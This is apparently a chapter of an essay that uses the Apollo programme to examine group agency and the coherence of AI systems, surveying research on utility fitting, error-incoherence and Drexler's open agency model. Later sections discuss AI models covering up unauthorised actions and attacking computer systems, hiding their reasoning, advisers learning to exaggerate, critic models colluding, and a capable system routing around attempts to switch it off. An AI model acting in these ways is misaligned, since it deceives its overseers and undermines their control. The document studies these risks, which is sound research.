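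Some philosophers object that List and Pettit overlook strategic voting. Manager A does not want to fly but thinks the rocket is ready. If the managers vote only on the two vehicles, A can block the flight by falsely voting that the rocket is not ready. The group will then officially believe that the rocket isn't ready, though two of its three members think it is. An observer could explain this belief only by knowing that A did not want to fly. NASA did something similar when it defended its early-delivery bonuses with a North American forecast that Huntsville itself considered highly optimistic.

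### Reaching a target despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of targets, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. His definition makes no reference to beliefs and covers the whole system, without first separating an agent from the things it acts on.

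Flint's simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly applies the rule:

New x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If x is 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the program gradually climbs to about 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program comes back down to 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after this kind of interference.

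The program works only from some starting numbers, although Flint suggests that any will do. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,899 and then overshoots further with every step. Flint does say elsewhere in the essay that every optimising system has limits beyond which it stops recovering.

A team of builders with a blueprint is also an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it the next day. A tree is one too. It keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, although no part of it is an agent directing the rest. A system can therefore pass Flint's test whether or not it contains an agent.

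Apollo also passes this test, since it reached its target despite the fire, the late lander and a Saturn V flight that lost two engines. Flint notes that a robot moving a vase can cope if someone moves the vase, but a small change to the robot itself may stop it working. Before the first landing, Apollo lost five people who had been steering it (Kennedy, Holmes, Shea, Seamans and Webb), but others took over their work and the program continued.

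This is still weaker evidence than we have for the square root program, because Apollo happened only once and anyone can run the program a thousand times. If an oxygen tank had burst on Apollo 8 instead of Apollo 13, historians might now describe the programme as fragile. ELDO and the Soviet N1 project also had engineers working towards a target, but they failed to recover, so having such a team is not enough to ensure recovery.

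Flint also asks how easily someone could give a system a different target. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can make it move the vase somewhere else, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells. Apollo was fairly easy to redirect within its overall goal. In August 1968, George Low won senior managers' support for sending Apollo 8 to the Moon in five days. Redirecting the whole programme to Mars would have required a new coalition, and most of the public opposed paying for it.

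One critic objects that Flint's definition includes pandemics and runaway global warming, and thinks an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can reach its goal without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. Apollo also meets this stricter condition. When it began, nobody knew how people would cope with long periods of weightlessness or what the Moon's surface was like, and NASA flew missions to find out.

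### Was Apollo a single agent?

Apollo was arguably a single, tightly centralised agent. It had one goal with a deadline, more precise than most goals individual people pursue. One agency received the money, chose the contractors and approved design changes, and one director, Phillips, oversaw the programme from Washington. People who had argued against headquarters' decisions still carried them out. Huntsville built the rocket for the chosen route even though that route gave it less work, and North American replaced the head of its space business when Webb insisted.

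On this view, a system can be an agent even if its work and knowledge are divided among its parts. No single brain cell contains a person's whole plan. People are also still agents when their desires conflict, such as when they want both to finish a report and to go to bed. NASA's disputes about speed and science could be the same kind of conflict on a larger scale.

Nobody in Apollo had authority over all the parties who disagreed. Webb could overrule Holmes, and Kennedy could dismiss Webb, but neither Kennedy nor Webb could order Congress to pay. The contractors had other customers and could refuse NASA's terms. Even inside NASA, Holmes and Shea needed the willing cooperation of the Houston and Huntsville centres, which had different traditions, so they persuaded both to accept a route to the Moon instead of ordering them to.

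The loss of Apollo's goal after the landing is weaker evidence that it wasn't a single agent than it may seem. A traveller who has caught her flight no longer wants a taxi, and she is still one agent. Apollo differs because its members disagreed about what to do next and had no way to decide as one body. The scientists wanted more landings, most of the public opposed paying for a trip to Mars, and NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, cancelled missions to save money.

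Much of the disagreement depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. NASA's human spaceflight organisation had a clear chain of command and binding procedures, so it has a good claim to be a group agent. The coalition that paid for Apollo and built it has a weaker claim. Neither was a unitary agent, because different people set the goal, made the plans and carried them out.

### Taking an agent apart

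Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who study the future of AI, have tried to describe agents that are divided in this way. They think an effective agent needs four things, which a unitary agent has all together but which different systems can provide. Apollo's were spread roughly as follows:

| What an agent needs | Who mainly provided it in Apollo |
|---|---|
| Goals | The president and Congress |
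| Planning | NASA headquarters and the field centres |
| Awareness of the situation | Engineers, inspectors and flight controllers |
| Capacity to act | Contractors and astronauts |

People already divide agency in many other ways. Someone who asks a coach for advice keeps her own goals but gets help with planning. A patient who follows a doctor's treatment at home relies on the doctor to understand the situation and plan the treatment. An executor assesses the situation, plans and acts to achieve the goals of someone who has died.

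Money complicates this, because an agent can use it to hire other agents. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask whether the hired systems then belong to the larger agent. Whether Grumman was part of Apollo or a supplier to it depends on what one wants to explain. To explain why the lander existed, one can treat Grumman as part of NASA's capacity to act, but explaining the lander's cost requires considering Grumman's own goals.

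They also suggest that a system could make good plans without having goals of its own. People can do this to some extent, as when a homeowner imagines how a burglar would break in. They also warn, however, that developers might find it hard to build a strong planner without hidden aims. Apollo gives some reason to take the warning seriously, since many of its planners belonged to centres or companies that would gain if a particular plan were chosen.

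One reader doubted that people could combine these parts freely. An agent often has to act in order to learn more, and its goals determine what it needs to know, so parts that have developed together should work better. Apollo's managers had this problem when they tried to separate awareness from action. The people building the Saturn V's second stage knew the most about it, but they also had the most to lose by reporting that it was late, so headquarters had to send Phillips's team to the factory to find out.

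### Agents made of agents

AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks existing mathematics cannot properly describe an agent whose parts are also agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify such systems. He looks for at least two levels at which it is useful to attribute goals and beliefs, such as a company and its departments.

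Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level, though he has not yet found one. A theory that models the members as agents but turns their vote into a contract cannot treat the group as a member of something larger. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood pieces of it but nobody had found the common mathematics.

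A reviewer of Kulveit's essay was not fully convinced that hierarchy was the right frame, but agreed that people need to know when a group of agents counts as a single agent. The reviewer offered a small model in which two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. An observer may treat a player as an agent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes that player's choice the single best one.

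Suppose both players toss a coin. The first may want the results to match and believe that the second would counter any definite choice. Tossing then gives the first player a 50 per cent chance of success, while choosing heads or tails gives none. The second may want the results to differ and believe the same about the first. Each then has a good reason to toss, so each counts as an agent.

The pair does not. If u gives the pair's utility for each result, tossing both coins is worth the average of the four possibilities:

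[u(heads, heads) + u(heads, tails) + u(tails, heads) + u(tails, tails)] ÷ 4

An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, so the pair could always do at least as well by choosing one of the four results directly. Tossing is never the single best choice for the pair, and the observer cannot attribute it to a shared goal.

### Coalitions inside an agent

Richard Ngo has been developing a theory in which an agent's behaviour results from bargaining between its subagents. *Coalitional agency* treats the agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and negotiate over how the agent changes. One example is a person who respects the wishes of her younger self. Another is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still has to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

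In a coalition like this, a member can keep influence it gained early, even after others become much more capable. This can happen with people, as it did in Apollo. Kennedy's death helped protect his goal, because Johnson and Webb could defend it as his wish.

Ngo acknowledges that the theory is speculative and has gaps. Nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains, so a later version of the agent may break promises that an earlier, less informed version made. Another gap is what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which the divisions between an organisation's parts gradually break down and it works less and less well. Ngo worries that a coalition will cause this rot by letting many subagents influence every decision. He suggests giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time, though they may not trust a reorganisation from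 above.

NASA used both remedies. The Saturn V's change boards limited who took part in each decision, and Mueller reorganised the links between headquarters and the centres. Even so, NASA's instructions became hard to follow.

In later work, Ngo argues that a coalition needs a way of making decisions in which nobody gains by lying. For example, two people can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. A critic replied that a coalition whose members bargain efficiently will still maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, perhaps after tossing a coin to choose the weights. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails in practice, because each party has an incentive to exaggerate its costs before the deal and to break the deal if it turns out badly. Apollo partly supports his first point. Its contractors misrepresented their costs,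 but they made them look low to win the work and let them rise afterwards.

### Robustness and efficiency

Ngo's contrast between efficient centralised agents and robust distributed ones depends on robustness, which he admits he cannot yet define precisely. A robust agent has to perform well in situations that nobody predicted, but any list of test situations would include only predicted ones. Flint's definition helps a little, because an observer can count the kinds of disturbance a system survives, but the observer cannot count kinds that nobody has thought of.

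Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, asked how Ngo would classify a group of independent agents who all share the same values. Dai expects such groups to be common among AIs, either because AIs with different values agree on a compromise or because copies of one AI coordinate better than their rivals. Their members would have no reason to lie to one another. Dai thought it would be misleading to call such a group centralised, because centralised organisations usually have a hierarchy and members who want different things, and this group would have neither.

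Ngo replied that agents can share values without trusting one another. He gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but cannot act together. Dai answered that these citizens do not really share values, because each would prefer someone else to take the risk. Ngo agreed that the example was imperfect, but argued that even two AIs with identical goals might not be sure of this, and each would then prefer to keep resources for itself.

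The Apollo 11 radar fault suggests that Dai's group would have problems even if its members trusted one another completely. The engineers trusted one another well enough, but they did not know that they needed to talk. Copies of an AI might do better because they could exchange information much faster than people, but they would still have to work out who needed which information.

Some of Ngo's readers think centralised agents will win in the long run, including the one who argued that the first AI able to stop its rivals would do so. Ngo accepts that a single leader can take over a coalition, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but he thinks countries that avoid this tend to overtake those that don't. Another reader replied that this advantage would last only until AI could do most human work. That reader pointed out that democracies began to dominate only in the eighteenth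 century, and expects dictatorships to become viable again and perhaps overtake them.

Ngo concedes that centralised planning could work better than distributed agency at a high enough level of ability. The chess program Stockfish sometimes makes moves that violate every rule of thumb, and these moves work because it has calculated so far ahead. An agent that could plan as precisely in the real world would have little use for independent parts to catch its mistakes. Ngo thinks that level of ability is far beyond what he would call superintelligence, so the dispute is largely about how much a very capable AI will still fail to foresee.

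The race to the Moon does not settle when a distributed system counts as an agent. The Soviet state was more centralised than the American one, but its losing Moon programme was less centralised than Apollo.

### When every subagent gains

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives part of this theory a mathematical form. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and assumes that the agent favours the outcomes it considers likely. This assumption comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. It also suits language models, which developers train to give high probability to the text that comes next. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome.

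The researchers compare two ways of combining agents. One averages their probabilities. The other raises each agent's probabilities to a power equal to that agent's weight, then multiplies and rescales the results as Dietrich's rule does. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

Suppose that A and B have equal weight and mostly favour the same plan, but each also has a variant of its own:

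| Outcome | A's probability | B's probability | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plan | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9375 |
| A's variant | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03125 |
| B's variant | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03125 |

Using natural logarithms, A's expected utility on its own is:

0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.09 × ln 0.09 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.358

Averaging lowers this to −0.445, and multiplying raises it to −0.318. The same is true of B. Multiplying helps because it reduces the probability of anything either agent considers unlikely, which leaves more probability for the plan they share.

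Lee and colleagues' main result is that all the members can gain in this way when there are at least three outcomes. This is impossible if there are only two outcomes or if the group averages its members' probabilities. With two outcomes, the combined probability lies between the members' own, so at least one member's preferred outcome becomes less likely. Averaging is like choosing a member at random to decide everything, which can be very bad for the others.

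The theorem shows that such groups exist, but not that they are common. If A and B each gave the shared plan a probability of only 0.60, their own variant 0.30 and the other's 0.10, multiplying would lower both agents' expected utility from −0.898 to −0.966. In this example, both benefit from joining only if they agree strongly. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents cannot all gain, whatever weights they use, and that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Apollo had cases of the latter. For example, NASA gained from agreeing on lunar orbit rendezvous, but Huntsville gave up half the rockets it had expected to launch for each landing.

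The model uses the same kind of object at every level, as Kulveit demands, because combining several sets of probabilities produces another set of probabilities. Lee and colleagues use it to study how training might affect the different characters a language model can adopt. They show that if training strengthens a friendly character while keeping the language model's overall behaviour almost the same, an opposing character can grow stronger too. This follows largely from assuming that behaviour barely changes, since something must then offset the friendlier character. They present the model as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found these characters in a real system.

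The model's main weakness when applied to organisations is that it treats expecting an outcome as a way of wanting it. For example, Phillips expected the Saturn V's second stage to be late, and he went to North American to try to prevent the delay.

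## How coherent organisations and AI systems are when measured

Coherence theorems describe how an agent with one utility function would behave, but do not show whether capable agents behave that way. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that more capable systems will pursue a single goal more consistently. Researchers have tried to check this assumption, first by asking people for their opinions and later by testing AI models directly.

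### A survey of opinions

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that more intelligent agents behave more coherently, because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth and yet often undermine their own plans. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

To test it, he recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them compiled a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked the list by intelligence. Another six ranked it by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour. He did not tell them what he expected to find.

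The more intelligent one group thought an entity was, the less coherent the other group tended to think it was. This held among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models. People judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

The survey measured what a few people with similar training believed, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The people ranking intelligence largely agreed, but those ranking coherence often did not, perhaps because they understood the word differently. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. NASA's early-delivery bonuses could look incoherent to an outsider for the same reason.

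For organisations, Sohl-Dickstein suggested a more objective measure of incoherence, the share of money, staff or time spent on work not directly linked to the mission. In Webb's letter to Kennedy, the landing took about 74 per cent of the budget request. The other 26 per cent was incoherent if NASA's mission was the landing, as Kennedy thought, but almost none of the request was if the mission was pre-eminence in space, as Webb thought, so an observer has to decide whose goal to use before measuring coherence.

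Even if the survey was right, less coherent systems could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 200 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.6, effectiveness rises from 80 to 120.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test AI models themselves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

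Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around the right answer.

Suppose two models repair a piece of software, and four tests check each repair. Model A always passes the same two tests and fails the other two. Model B passes each test in half of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the averages over the four tests are:

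| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bias² | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.50 |

The two models fail equally often, but only A fails predictably. A could be pursuing the wrong goal, or it could have never learned a particular skill.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being shut down. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time, though this was one of the most variable cases in the data.

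The researchers' most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so they compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but similar accuracy. But when the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is struggling, not only a cause of inconsistency.

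Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than smaller models' mistakes on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and it did not appear in the Llama 3 family on the general knowledge test.

A model's bias and variance can both fall while its error-incoherence rises. If bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.3 to 0.2, total error falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but the share due to variance rises from a third to a half. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

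Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging five answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 50 to 17 per cent. NASA could not have found the lander's true weight by averaging Houston's and Vought's figures, because both were too low. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for actions, since many cannot be undone.

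Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal its developers gave it in training, and they think research on that problem becomes relatively more important.

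An essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with pursuing goals. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, but it hardly ever makes mistakes, and its goals could still be harmful. The essay also complains that the paper more or less assumes that models won't deliberately deceive people.

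The objection about goals is right, but it weakens the conclusion about accidents more than it weakens the measurements. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, calculating bias and variance requires a known right answer. A model with a hidden aim might answer science questions exactly as a model without one would. The results still count against assuming that a capable model will carry out long tasks reliably, whatever its aim.

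### Fitting utilities to an AI's choices

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had found signs of increasing coherence by asking models what they preferred (*Utility Engineering*, 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required them to answer only "A" or "B". Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

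There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so they asked about only some of them, using a program that chose the most informative pairs. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the AI chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

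where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The AI should then choose x over y 84 per cent of the time, and y over z equally often. It should choose x over z 98 per cent of the time. The researchers can check such predictions against answers that they did not use to fit the utilities. If an AI often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

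The utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models' preferences were also firmer and less contradictory. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is the value expected utility theory requires.

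These utilities partly matched models' answers outside the forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But this tested only written answers, and a model's actions could differ from them.

The preferences fitted to a model's pairwise choices can be consistent with one another and still conflict with what the model says about itself. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that a model like this may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

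### Tests of moral consistency

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), the economist Avner Seror used a stricter method on a narrower subject. Seror asked 39 models how far they agreed with five moral statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model first answered freely, then chose from 100 ready-made sets of answers in each of 160 rounds. Seror built these sets so that moving one answer in a given direction usually limited how far another could move, as a shopper with a fixed budget gives up one thing to buy another.

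This allowed Seror to use a test that economists apply to shoppers. If someone buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she should not later buy pears when she could have afforded apples. A utility function can explain all her purchases if and only if they contain no contradictions of this kind, including indirect ones. Each model could choose from only a random selection of the possible answers, so even a consistent model might have to contradict itself. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated ones that chose at random from the same lists.

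Seven models did better than at least 95 per cent of their random counterparts. If all 39 had been choosing at random, about two would have passed, so some of the models probably had fairly stable preferences in the test. But 32 did not pass, and several chose the first option every time. One of the seven was Llama 3.2-1b, a very small model, which does not fit the idea that larger models are more consistent.

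*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites both Mazeika's and Seror's studies as evidence that advanced models can have stable internal goals and values. Seror's results support this only weakly. He warns that the models' consistent answers may only imitate moral language in the training data, and he did not test whether small changes to the prompt would alter them.

A newer study, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), did test one such change. It gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violated a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. It grouped the stories into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, producing 60 sets of choices across the five models.

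In 36 of the 60 sets, the principles could be ranked so that the model's answers favoured the higher-ranked principle at least half the time in every pair. Only eight sets met a 90 per cent threshold, and GPT-5.2 produced six of them. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the principle that had ranked as the worst to violate in Grok's answers fell to second from last.

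When the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. But these averages did not match the rankings in the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can create an order that was never there:

| Probability of choosing | First order | Reversed order | Average |
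|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| y over z | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| x over z | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

In the first order, the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the reversed order, it prefers y to x, z to y and x to z. Averaging the two nevertheless gives a consistent ranking, with x above y and y above z. In the example of the routes to the Moon, majority voting did the opposite and turned consistent individual rankings into a cycle.

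Mazeika and colleagues also pooled answers from both orders of the options, so averaging could explain some of the coherence they found, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that chooses y more often than x in one order can choose x at most 75 per cent of the time overall, so a model that chooses x more often than that must prefer x in both orders. Larger models had stronger preferences, which left less room for reversals between orders. Wasson and colleagues also asked different questions from Mazeika and colleagues, and averaged over stories whose different severity may call for different judgements. They ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, and note that people's moral choices can also depend on the order of the options.

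### Training that does not carry over

If one set of values guided everything a model did, changing those values should change its behaviour in many situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

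This suggests that a model's behaviour may come from many separate habits rather than from one set of values. Alternatively, the model may have more general values, and the training may add local exceptions without changing them. Either way, someone who tests a model's character in one setting cannot assume it will be the same elsewhere.

*AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research from May and June 2026, reports that alignment training generalised when it taught models the reasons for good behaviour in varied contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores on it, but not their results in separate audits. The narrowness that Lindsey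 describes may therefore depend partly on how developers train a model.

Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A cover-up usually takes several steps toward the same goal, so a model can be coherent enough to do harm during a single task even if its character changes from one context to another.

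### Stated preferences and long action

These findings are compatible because they are about different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between outcomes were consistent with each other, whether or not anyone would approve of them. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error in reaching a known target came from variation between attempts. A system can rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing about the one it prefers.

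Suppose a model always gives the same answer when asked which outcome it prefers, but at each step of a task it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake that ruins the result. It will complete a 10-step task about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It would succeed more often if it made fewer mistakes or noticed and corrected them, but not if its preferences were more consistent. Apollo's engineers noticed and corrected mistakes by firing rocket stages on test stands before flying them.

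The coherence of future systems will depend largely on whether they become good at this kind of correction. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long task unless something corrects it, but they did not investigate what causes it in the models they tested. Developers could train later models to check their own work better. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, and wondered whether people do something similar when they form an organisation with a mission.

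Tests that rely on what a model writes may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less about its aims. Sohl-Dickstein suggested treating a simultaneous rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign. To detect this, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same long tasks and check whether each model pursues the same aim in different settings.

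## Organising AI systems like a large project

Apollo's engineers made many mistakes, and the programme succeeded partly because other people found them in time. Eric Drexler thinks people could use very capable AI in a similar way, with separate systems for planning, criticism, choice, execution and monitoring. He calls this an agency architecture.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, engineering design and AI research itself. Drexler argued that these services could together do anything people expect of a superintelligence, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. Large language models later made part of this idea concrete, since a user can ask a model for twenty plans and discard nineteen. Drexler built the scheme in *The Open Agency Model* around this ability.

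His scheme divides the work into roles without limiting how capable the systems are, so a very capable model could fill any role. He proposes it for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He accepts that a unitary agent may be the best choice for driving a car or playing a board game.

### One task, role by role

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined giving a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody would sensibly organise cancer research as one task for one system. Suppose instead that a health agency has 200 million dollars and five years to find a treatment for one kind of cancer.

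The agency first describes its goal, budget and limits, and several models compete to propose plans. The plans might involve a new drug, a vaccine or a better way of delivering an existing drug. The model that writes a plan does not carry it out, so a model that proposed seizing laboratories would not gain control of them. If the agency has described the wrong goal, it can write a new request, whereas an agent with its own goal might resist changes to it.

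Other models then criticise the proposals. One might find that a plan needs more laboratory space than the agency can rent, and another that it would give patients a drug nobody has tested on animals. Drexler's main defence against collusion is that a planner could hide something only if every critic missed it or stayed silent.

People choose the plan with advice from AI systems. Drexler expects leaders to keep this role even under competitive pressure, because strategy rarely has to change within seconds. Leaders can also decide slowly, in advance, to authorise fast action. For example, the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike.

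An adviser might manipulate the people who choose. Drexler's remedy is to train it on how well its advice works if people follow it, and not on whether they follow it. Suppose a plan would bring a benefit of 10, and the agency would accept an honest description of it half the time and an exaggerated one nine times in ten. Training on results gives these average scores:

- Honest description: 0.5 × 10 = 5
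- Exaggerated description: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The adviser would learn to exaggerate. But if its developers score only the plan's benefit once the agency has accepted it, both descriptions earn 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

Specialised systems then carry out the plan as bounded tasks, each with a fixed budget, deadline and authority. One system might have to test 400 compounds on cell cultures by June for less than three million dollars. Drexler argues that such a task, unlike an open-ended goal, gives a system no reason to seek power, because the system does best by finishing on time and using few resources.

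Finally, monitoring systems check spending, results and compliance with the law, and report to people, who revise the plan. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats corrigibility as a normal part of the work, because a sensible plan includes ways to change it.

The agency would not need to understand how a model thought of its plan. Drexler thinks it is more important that people can interpret proposals than the processes that produce them. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* replied that developers would surely make a single general AI write out its plans too, and that a written plan is not enough to make either design safe. The reader also doubted that a system with many parts is easy to correct, since people often find it very hard to change a corporation's goals.

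### Would one part still be dangerous?

In 2022 Soares published short replies to several safety proposals, including Drexler's, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them. He expected Drexler's plan to fail because the separate systems would not matter much if they lacked what makes intelligence powerful, and any system that had it would bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expected someone else's undivided AI to improve rapidly and end the world before people with divided systems could stop it.

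Drexler allows his components to be highly capable, so he has to address the risk that one is dangerous. A model that can design a cancer drug can probably also design a poison, and might hide a harmful step in an attractive plan. Separating planning from execution helps only if a reviewer recognises that step. Drexler would use critic models as capable as the planner, so much of his case depends on whether they would review plans honestly.

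Soares also argues that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps returning to a target whatever gets in its way. Nobody can fully plan a five-year research programme in advance, because the right next step depends on what the experiments show. A system that succeeds must therefore be good at noticing obstacles and getting round them, and its target need not be the one its developers intended. People who try to switch it off would be another obstacle for it to get round.

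Critics of this argument replied that a model might be excellent at answering "What should we do next to achieve X?" without itself pursuing X. If someone asked it about Y instead, it would plan for Y just as well. A larger system built around the model could then keep working towards a goal that its users can change.

Apollo wanted the landing in Soares's sense, though many of the people who worked on it did not need to want it. So a system can pursue a goal persistently even if many of its parts do not. But Apollo also had people such as Webb and Low who worked persistently towards the landing, so it cannot show that a project would succeed without such people.

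In Drexler's scheme, the people who choose and revise plans can supply this persistence. But this takes time, and a research programme may meet thousands of small obstacles a day. Its managers would be tempted to let an AI system deal with these, and then with larger ones. Drexler's distinction between strategy and fast decisions helps to identify which decisions are dangerous to delegate, but many fall between steering a missile and setting a nation's nuclear policy.

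### Competing for a budget

A reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that the whole system could go wrong even if each component were mostly aligned, because components would face enormous pressure to win larger budgets. If the health agency gives more work to the planning system whose plans it approves most often, it will gradually select for persuasiveness.

Another reader answered that deception would leave a record, and that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them. This works if people catch the deception and the threat of being dropped affects how the model behaves. Drexler himself argued in his 2019 report that activities unrelated to a task cost money, so competition should remove them. That is plausible when the buyer can measure the result, but NASA could measure when Boeing delivered a rocket stage and still paid for speed it could not use.

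Drexler concedes part of this objection. He expects companies that compete for customers to produce advice that appeals to people but harms them, as they already do with false news stories. Companies could still use his method of training honest advisers, but those that profit from exaggeration have little reason to.

### Would the systems collude?

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints Drexler's list of the conditions that affect collusion:

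| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few participants | There are many |
| It can succeed without everyone | One defector can ruin it |
| Participants have similar histories and aims | They differ, or have opposing aims |
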